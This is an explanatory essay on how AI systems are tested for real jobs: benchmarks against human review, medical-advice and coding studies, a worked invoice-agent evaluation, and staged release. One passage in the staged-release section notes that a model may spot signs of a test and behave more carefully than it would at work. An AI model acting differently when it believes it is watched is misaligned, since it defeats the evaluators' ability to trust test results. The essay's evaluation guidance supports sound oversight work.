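Suppose a health service tries out two systems on its telephone advice line. Each decides whether 1,000 callers need to go to hospital and gets 950 decisions right. Each also flags 100 decisions for a nurse to review. One system flags its least confident decisions, which include 40 of its 50 errors. The other flags decisions at random.

| | Flags doubtful cases | Flags at random |
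|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 95% | 95% |
| Errors among the 100 flagged cases | 40 | About 5 |
| Errors among the other 900 | 10 | About 45 |
| Accuracy after review, if the nurse corrects every error she sees | 99% | About 95.5% |

The nurse does the same amount of work in both cases, but more than four times as many errors get past her with random flagging. The systems differ in discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank them as equal. The number of remaining errors also depends on the reviewer. If the nurse catches only 80% of the flagged errors, 18 errors remain with the first system and about 46 with the second.

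Even the number of remaining errors can be misleading, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. If the first system's ten remaining errors are all missed emergencies, and the second system's 45 are all unnecessary trips, the first system does about 22 times as much harm despite making fewer errors. The health service would need to count each kind of error separately.

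A simple rule tells a system when to hand a case over. If p is the chance that its decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of a review, the system should refer the case whenever

p × L > c

Suppose a reviewer would always get the case right, a review costs $10, an unnecessary trip to hospital costs $40, and the health service values the harm from a missed emergency at $10,000. The system can then send a caller to hospital without review if the chance that the trip is unnecessary is no more than 25%, but it should leave a caller at home without review only if the chance of an emergency is no more than 0.1%. The system has to estimate the chance of each kind of error, so a single confidence figure isn't enough. Its estimates also have to be accurate for very small risks, and checking that takes thousands of cases.

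### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), which could ask them questions. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

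The table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the full written scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. So nearly a third of the cases went wrong because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and about another third because the participant left it out of the final answer.

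Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Participants were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random.

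The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43% of all answers were correct. Even on their own, the models averaged only 56.3% on this choice. The 95% figure doesn't reflect this weakness, although the decision to call an ambulance matters more to a patient than the name of the illness.

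The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with each model. Tests with simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real participants. τ-bench and OSWorld 2.0 also use a language model to play the customer or user, so they could miss the same kind of failure.

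The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to current systems. The participants were acting out an illness, and someone who really had the symptoms might describe them better. The models were also much older than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, a skill missing from many of the study's conversations. If Astra also does this with worried patients, a new trial could have quite different results. Astra's 63.4% on HealthBench Professional isn't enough to determine this, because another language model grades the replies and no patient has to act on them.

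Some of the earlier research that Bean and colleagues review is more favourable to AI. Evaluators rated clinical documents written by language models as equal to or better than those written by doctors. In one study, doctors who used a language model were slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, but in another, AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI system alone did better than the doctors, whether or not they had its help. So a strong test result can reflect real ability even if the people using the system get little benefit from it. An X-ray contains most of the facts the system needs, whereas a member of the public has to supply them.

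### Accepting a change to a software project

A programming benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified counts a change to a program as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads the change and decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

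The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, after adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Their reasons varied widely in seriousness. Some changes were just wordy or ignored the project's style, which a maintainer can fix in minutes. Others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Neither the test score nor the acceptance rate properly shows this improvement.

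The models had one attempt and couldn't ask the maintainers questions or respond to their comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. For this reason, METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better instructions to close some of it. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

FrontierCode is designed to grade code changes as a project's maintainers would. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for their project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by the maintainers, including whether the change follows the project's conventions. Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly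 passes 81% fewer bad changes than SWE-Bench Pro. But the maintainers set the criteria in advance, so a flaw nobody foresaw could still get through. The agent also works alone from a single problem report and cannot ask what the maintainer wants.

Leading models' scores are much closer by this standard than in mathematics. On the hardest 100 tasks in version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53.3% and Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4%, although Astra leads Opus 5 by 24 points on FrontierMath Tier 4. On version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. A more expensive model doesn't always do much better. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

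### Office and freelance work

Three benchmarks come closer to paid work outside programming. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*) has tasks created by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers banking, consulting and law. The table draws on Brand and Burnham's (2026) comparison of all three, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, and on newer results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

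| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | Human evaluators | A language model |
| Standard for success | Better than a professional's work, or a tie | At least as good as the paid freelancer's work | A list of facts that the answer must contain |
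| Top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

In all of these benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions, can't ask questions, and submits one result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the files that the task requires, so the model never has to notice that something is missing, but APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks that a person assigns and then checks.

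GPT-5.2 Pro's result on GDPval is impressive. Judges preferred its work to a human professional's in 60% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26%, and called 14% a tie. But these percentages measure only the judges' preferences, not how serious any mistakes were. For example, one task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. A quote could lose the comparison because of a dull layout or a wrong price, but only the wrong price would cost the manufacturer money. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether the judges looked past superficial qualities, as a paying customer would have to.

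On the Remote Labor Index, the top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. A better set-up may explain some of the increase. In the latest tests, each model had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Most results still fell short of professional quality. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work, including a redesigned engagement ring, and considers none of them acceptable as finished products.

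Clients had paid an average of about $600 per project, and the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150. Only about one in six attempts succeeds, so if Fable 5 spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950. Someone would also have to check every result to find the acceptable ones.

Telling good work from bad can be hard. One project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude. A client would discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to check such work and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The automated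 judge still ranked the models well, so it could help someone choose between them, but it overstated both models' pass rates by a factor of two to three.

This is a reason for some caution about APEX-Agents, which also uses a language model as judge. But its judge has an easier task, because it checks mostly written answers for particular facts.

On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, unlike in METR's tests of mostly technical tasks. The models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't safely assume that short jobs are the best ones to give to a model.

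### The missing GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in late October, and none seems to have appeared since. The closest result in the announcement is 59.3% on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI still uses GDPval in its research on how businesses use its reasoning models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, found that departments whose kind of work had gained most on GDPval with GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use of the most advanced models fastest. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This weak relationship accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only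 19 of them, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time. People may also use a model more without getting better work from it.

A high GDPval score doesn't guarantee good results on harder professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked difficult tasks from fields including finance, law and chip design for *GDPx*, and the best model scored 12%. Neither 12% nor 74% measures the share of professional work that AI can do, because each score depends on which tasks the designers chose.

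### Are human professionals more reliable?

Defenders of AI systems often point out, rightly, that human professionals are inconsistent too, and METR's study measured how large the effect can be. The changes METR gave the maintainers included 47 written by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. It would be unfair to expect a model's changes to reach 100%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap between the benchmark scores and the maintainers' decisions would have been 35 points instead of 24, so human inconsistency explains almost a third of the unadjusted gap.

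The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. But even if the rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would still be more than 15 points. Many of the rejected human changes also needed little work. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable.

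Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index should also be compared with what a human professional would score, rather than with 100%. If two equally skilled professionals did the same job, each would produce work at least as good as the other's about half the time, or somewhat more often if ties were common. By that standard, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval matches or exceeds the professionals' own performance. Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is still far below what a second freelancer would probably score, but that gap is much smaller than the gap to 100%.

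The right comparison depends on what people would do without the model. In the two studies of doctors that Bean and colleagues cite, the AI system alone did better than the doctors, so requiring a human decision could have led to more errors. In their own trial, the alternative was a member of the public with a search engine. Only about 43% of that group chose the right course of action, and the participants who used language models did no better.

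Similar error rates can also have different consequences. Doctors at different clinics tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion often catches an error. If a thousand clinics use the same model and it tends to miss one illness, they may all miss it, and asking the model again may produce the same wrong answer. A health service could then have fewer errors overall but more patients with the same untreated condition, and nobody would notice until someone compared the records.

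## How should a system be tested for a particular job?

The best way to test a system for a particular job is to run it on real cases from that job, in the set-up it will have in service, and compare the results with limits chosen in advance. Public benchmarks rarely come close to this, but they can help a company decide which systems are worth testing.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one check, which is whether tests of the same ability agree. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and their scores should agree less with tests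 of other abilities. A company choosing a system cares most about predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts later performance.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with these questions. Bean also led the medical-advice trial. The researchers narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, which 29 experts then reviewed.

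| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose test items entirely by convenience | 12.3% |
| Chose test items partly by convenience | 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

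Test questions chosen for convenience can be misleading. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

A benchmark can be valid for one claim but doubtful for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning, because it also depends on reading comprehension.

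The review covers only benchmarks from academic conferences, so it leaves out many that companies publish themselves. Some of the judgements were also difficult. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere, and the eight recommendations that came out of the review are useful to buyers as well as benchmark designers. Here is how they might apply to an agent that processes supplier invoices:

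| Recommendation | For an invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Test whether it handles this company's invoices correctly, not "finance skills" |
| Measure only that ability | Don't fail a correct payment because the agent's summary has the wrong layout |
| Use representative items | Sample last year's invoices, not the vendor's demonstration set |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If some cases come from an earlier trial, report those results separately |
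| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases back for later tests |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give a margin of error with every score |
| Analyse the errors | Read the full record of each wrong payment |
| Justify the test's validity | Check later whether the test predicted performance in service |

### Drawing up a shortlist

Public benchmarks are most useful for deciding which models to test, because no company can run its own test on every model. Models' rankings tend to carry over to new tasks better than their percentage scores do, so a model far behind the leaders on several relevant benchmarks is probably not worth testing.

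For an agent that will pay invoices, the closest public benchmark may be one such as *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company finance. Some of its questions ask for the total value of unposted invoices, or whether an invoice matches the order and the record of goods received. A good score is evidence that an agent can find information in a company's invoice records, but only weak evidence about whether it would pay the same invoice twice, because answering questions about invoices doesn't test how the agent makes payments.

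The company could pick two or three leading systems and perhaps a cheaper one. Small differences in their public scores don't matter at this stage, because the company's own test will compare them directly.

### Limits and cases

Suppose the company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists the main jobs in this kind of work, including extracting details from a PDF, checking them against orders and contracts, looking for duplicates, and making the payment. The agent has to decide whether to approve each invoice or refer it to a clerk.

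The company first decides how much failure it can tolerate. In this invented example, it wants the agent to handle at least 95% of invoices correctly, with no more than one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices after any human check. It sets these limits before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be tempted to accept whatever its favourite system scored. It also gives its clerks some of the same cases. If they make two wrong payments per 1,000, a limit of one holds the agent to a higher standard than the clerks currently meet. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, sets out a more formal four-stage method for building a test around an organization's own objectives.

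The company next chooses the test cases. About 95% of its invoices are ordinary. The rest are awkward cases, such as part deliveries, credit notes, duplicates sent under a new number, or requests to pay into a different bank account. A random sample of 300 invoices would contain only about 15 awkward ones. So the company randomly draws 200 ordinary invoices and 100 awkward ones, and later weights the results to match a normal month.

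Two accountants independently decide the right outcome for each case and then settle their disagreements. Mistakes at this stage affect measures of the agent's confidence as well as its average score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent will look overconfident if it is sure of a correct answer and the answer key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost all the agents.

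### Acceptance rules and set-up

A run passes if the agent records the right supplier, amount, currency and cost code, approves the invoice only if it matches the order and the goods received, and refers it to a clerk whenever company policy requires that.

The agent must also leave everything else alone. To check this, a program compares the whole accounting system and the outgoing email before and after each run. If the agent pays the right amount but also closes someone else's order, or emails one supplier another supplier's prices, the run fails. A run also fails if the agent makes an unnecessary referral, but the company counts these failures separately because they do little harm.

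The company tests the exact model version, harness, tools and settings that it plans to use, since changing any of them can change the results. It runs the tests on a copy of the accounting system and resets the copy after every run. Otherwise, a payment from the first run would make the same invoice look like a duplicate in the second.

The company runs each case five times, as in the Princeton study. In further runs, it rewords the instructions the way a hurried employee might, changes the date format, and makes some tools fail. An especially important fault occurs when an accounting system saves a payment but returns a timeout error. An agent that simply tries again will pay twice, so it should first check whether the payment went through. The company reports these further runs separately because such faults are much more common in the test than in normal use.

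The agent also rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after every decision. The company keeps these ratings, the referrals and a full transcript of each run.

### Results

Here are invented results for one agent over the 1,500 main runs:

| | Ordinary invoices | Awkward invoices | Weighted for a normal month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 100 | – |
| Average success | 98.0% | 82.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct in all five runs | 95.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
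| 95% interval for average success | 96.5–99.5% | 75.5–88.5% | 95.7–98.7% |

The weighted average is 0.95 × 98.0% + 0.05 × 82.0%, or 97.2%. Without the weights, the 1,500 runs would average 92.7%, because awkward invoices make up a third of the test but only a twentieth of the work. The third row shows that if the agent processed each invoice five times, it would get about one in 16 wrong at least once.

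Five runs on one invoice are not five independent pieces of evidence, since an invoice that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. To allow for this, the company first works out each case's own success rate over its five runs. Then

standard error = (standard deviation of the cases' success rates) / √(number of cases)

and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Among the ordinary invoices, the agent got 190 right every time, six right four times, two right three times and two never. The standard deviation of those rates is 0.112, so the standard error is 0.112/√200, or 0.8 percentage points. If the company had wrongly treated the 1,000 ordinary runs as independent, the interval would have been little more than half as wide.

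In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that also estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from the items rather than from repeated runs. In this example, most of the variation comes from the items, so running each ordinary invoice 100 times instead of five would narrow the interval only from ±1.5 points to ±1.4, while doubling the number of invoices would narrow it to ±1.1.

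The average also treats all failures alike, so the company puts a cost on each kind. It scales the failures in the test up or down to a month of 1,900 ordinary and 100 awkward invoices:

| Failure | Cost of each | Expected number a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary referral | $5 | 32.8 | $164 |
| Wrong cost code | $20 | 18.3 | $366 |
| Wrong amount or duplicate payment | $400 | 4.7 | $1,880 |
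| Payment to a fraudster's account | $25,000 | 0.2 | $5,000 |
| Total | | 56 | $7,410 |

The rarest failure accounts for two thirds of the estimated cost. In one of the 1,500 runs, the agent accepted a forged request to change a supplier's bank details. If that run had gone well, the estimate would have been $2,410. No affordable test could measure such a rare event precisely, so the company shouldn't rely on the agent to prevent it. It can have its payment software block any new bank account until a clerk has telephoned the supplier.

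The agent's confidence wouldn't have helped much either. Of the 16 wrong payments in the test, including the one to the fraudster, it reported confidence below 90% on only three. Ten of the 16 were for two duplicate invoices that it paid in every run.

### Assisted and unattended use

If a clerk checks every invoice before payment, the agent meets both limits. Even the bottom of the interval, 95.7%, is above the required 95%. The test suggests 2.45 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices before the check, and a clerk who catches 90% of them would let through about 0.25. The saving is still large, because the clerks would cost $4,000 a month at $2 per check, compared with $10,000 to process every invoice by hand at $5 each.

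The 90% figure needs testing too. People can become careless when nearly every draft they see is right, so the company could add known errors to some drafts and count how many the clerks find.

The estimate of 2.45 wrong payments per 1,000 is over the limit for an agent that pays invoices on its own. Blocking new bank accounts and adding an ordinary duplicate check would have prevented 11 of the 16 wrong payments and brought the estimate down to 1.35, which is still too high. The company would also have to confirm the improvement on new invoices, because it chose the fixes after seeing which cases failed.

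Limiting unattended use to ordinary invoices looks better, with one wrong payment in 1,000 runs. But those runs cover only 200 different invoices, far too few to support a limit of one in 1,000. Assisted use can supply the missing evidence, because every invoice a clerk checks is a new test case. About 3,000 in a row without a wrong payment would be enough, and the company receives that many in six weeks.

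### Expert time and automatic judges

Most of the work in this test is preparing the cases. If two accountants each spend ten minutes on each of the 300 invoices, the answer key takes 100 hours of expert time. A program can then mark all 1,500 runs by comparing the accounting records with the key, so repeating runs takes almost no extra expert time. Adding new invoices does more to narrow the interval, but each one takes another 20 minutes of expert time.

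A program can't easily mark everything. If the agent emails a supplier about a disputed charge, someone has to judge whether the message is accurate and polite. Companies often use another language model for this, but its marks can be too generous. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), people and a language model marked the same 20 consulting cases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.71 but differed by 8.5% on average, with the people giving the lower scores.

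A company can correct for a judge's errors if experts mark a sample of the same work. If the judge passes a share t of the good work and a share f of the bad work, then

true success rate = (judge's pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge passes 98% of good emails and 30% of bad ones. If 82% of the emails are actually good, the judge will pass 86% of them all, and the formula corrects this to 82%. The company has to measure t and f on its own cases and check them again for each new agent, since a judge may pass one agent's style more readily than another's.

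### Private test sets

The company's invoices are already a private test set, which gives it an advantage over most benchmark designers because public questions can end up in training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

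But secrecy makes a score harder to trust. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are good, and the owner of a private benchmark may sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works. For example, the owner of the SAT, the US college admissions test, keeps the questions confidential but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

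Test questions are harder to keep secret from an AI company than from students. A student remembers only some of the questions, but a tester who uses a model through an API has to send the full text of every question to the provider, which could store them and use them in training. The provider could instead give the tester the model itself, but that would put the provider's most valuable property at risk.

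Google DeepMind and several partners piloted a way around this problem, announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The pilot kept the model hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own.

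Both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and the encrypted model then went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the operator can't read. The hardware confirmed cryptographically that the enclave was running the approved code. In the MLCommons test, only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers.

The pilot showed that the method can work with a real commercial model, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes some gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. The model was small enough to run on a single chip. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, so the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

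Test questions can be poor even if they are kept hidden. MLCommons warns that results on its safety benchmark, AILuminate, vary considerably with the choice of prompts and contain noise from automatic marking.

An invoice test probably doesn't need an enclave. The company can forbid the provider by contract from storing its invoices or training on them. It never has to share its answer key, and it receives 2,000 new cases every month.

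### Evaluation as forecasting

A company tests an agent on old invoices to learn how it will handle future ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) proposes treating every evaluation as a forecast of this kind. Most benchmarks average results on items from many years into one score, but Thomas and colleagues measured how a model's score changed with the age of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on newer items when predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better on newer items when answering questions about the news.

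They then tested 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks and tried to predict each model's score in the next period. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all earlier years, reduced the typical error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth. Forecasting methods that use the whole sequence of scores reduced the error further on the monthly data.

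Using the dates also helped Thomas and colleagues choose a model. In the yearly data, it made them about half as likely to pick one that turned out more than two points worse than the best available. In the monthly data, using the latest score alone improved predictions of performance but not the choice of model. Much of the gain in prediction came from changes that affected all the models alike, which don't alter their ranking.

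Suppose the invoice agent's success rates over four quarters were 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%. The average, 96.5%, is comfortably above the company's minimum, but the latest figure only just meets it. If the decline continues at the same rate, the next figure will be 94%. The cause might be a new group of foreign suppliers or a change in how invoices look.

The tasks in the study were mostly short questions, classifications and summaries, so agents may not follow the same pattern. Most of Thomas and colleagues' datasets also had thousands of items. A company that checks only 50 invoices a month would see its latest score vary a lot by chance, so it should combine several recent months. In any case, recording the date of each test case is easy.

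### Staged release and monitoring

Even a good test can miss problems that appear only in real use, so the company introduces the agent in stages. At first, the agent processes live invoices without affecting payments while clerks do the work as usual, and the company compares the two sets of results. Next, the agent prepares drafts for the clerks to approve. If the results stay within the limits, the agent can start paying small, ordinary invoices from established suppliers, with a day's delay so that a clerk can still stop a payment.

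The first stage uses copies of real invoices, which also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Clues such as invented supplier names, or a system with no other activity, might lead it to behave more carefully than it would at work. If the agent still does much worse on live invoices than in the test, the test wasn't a good guide, whether or not the agent did worse because it had recognized the test.

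The agent can also change after release, because a provider may update the model behind a familiar name without telling customers. The company should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun a small set of old cases every week to detect changes. Providers eventually retire fixed versions too. In *Benchmark: 2.5 Flash vs 3.1 Flash-Lite vs Gemma 4 26B*, a developer whose product used a model about to be retired compared it with two possible replacements on the 12 prompts used in that product, and read all 36 replies. With only one reply per prompt, this test could reveal an obviously bad replacement but not one whose replies vary from run to run.

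Rerunning old cases won't reveal a change in the invoices. To detect one, a clerk needs to check a random sample of new invoices each week, including some the agent was sure about. Suppose the clerk checks 50, and the company investigates whenever three or more contain errors. If the true error rate is 1%, there will be a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the company has a 46% chance of noticing in any one week and a 91% chance within four.

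A sample of 50 will almost never include a payment to a fraudster. Suppliers' monthly statements can reveal missing and duplicate payments, and supplier complaints may reveal others. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends a system for reporting such incidents, as well as minimum reliability standards before release. When something goes wrong, the company can put the agent back to preparing drafts until it finds the cause.
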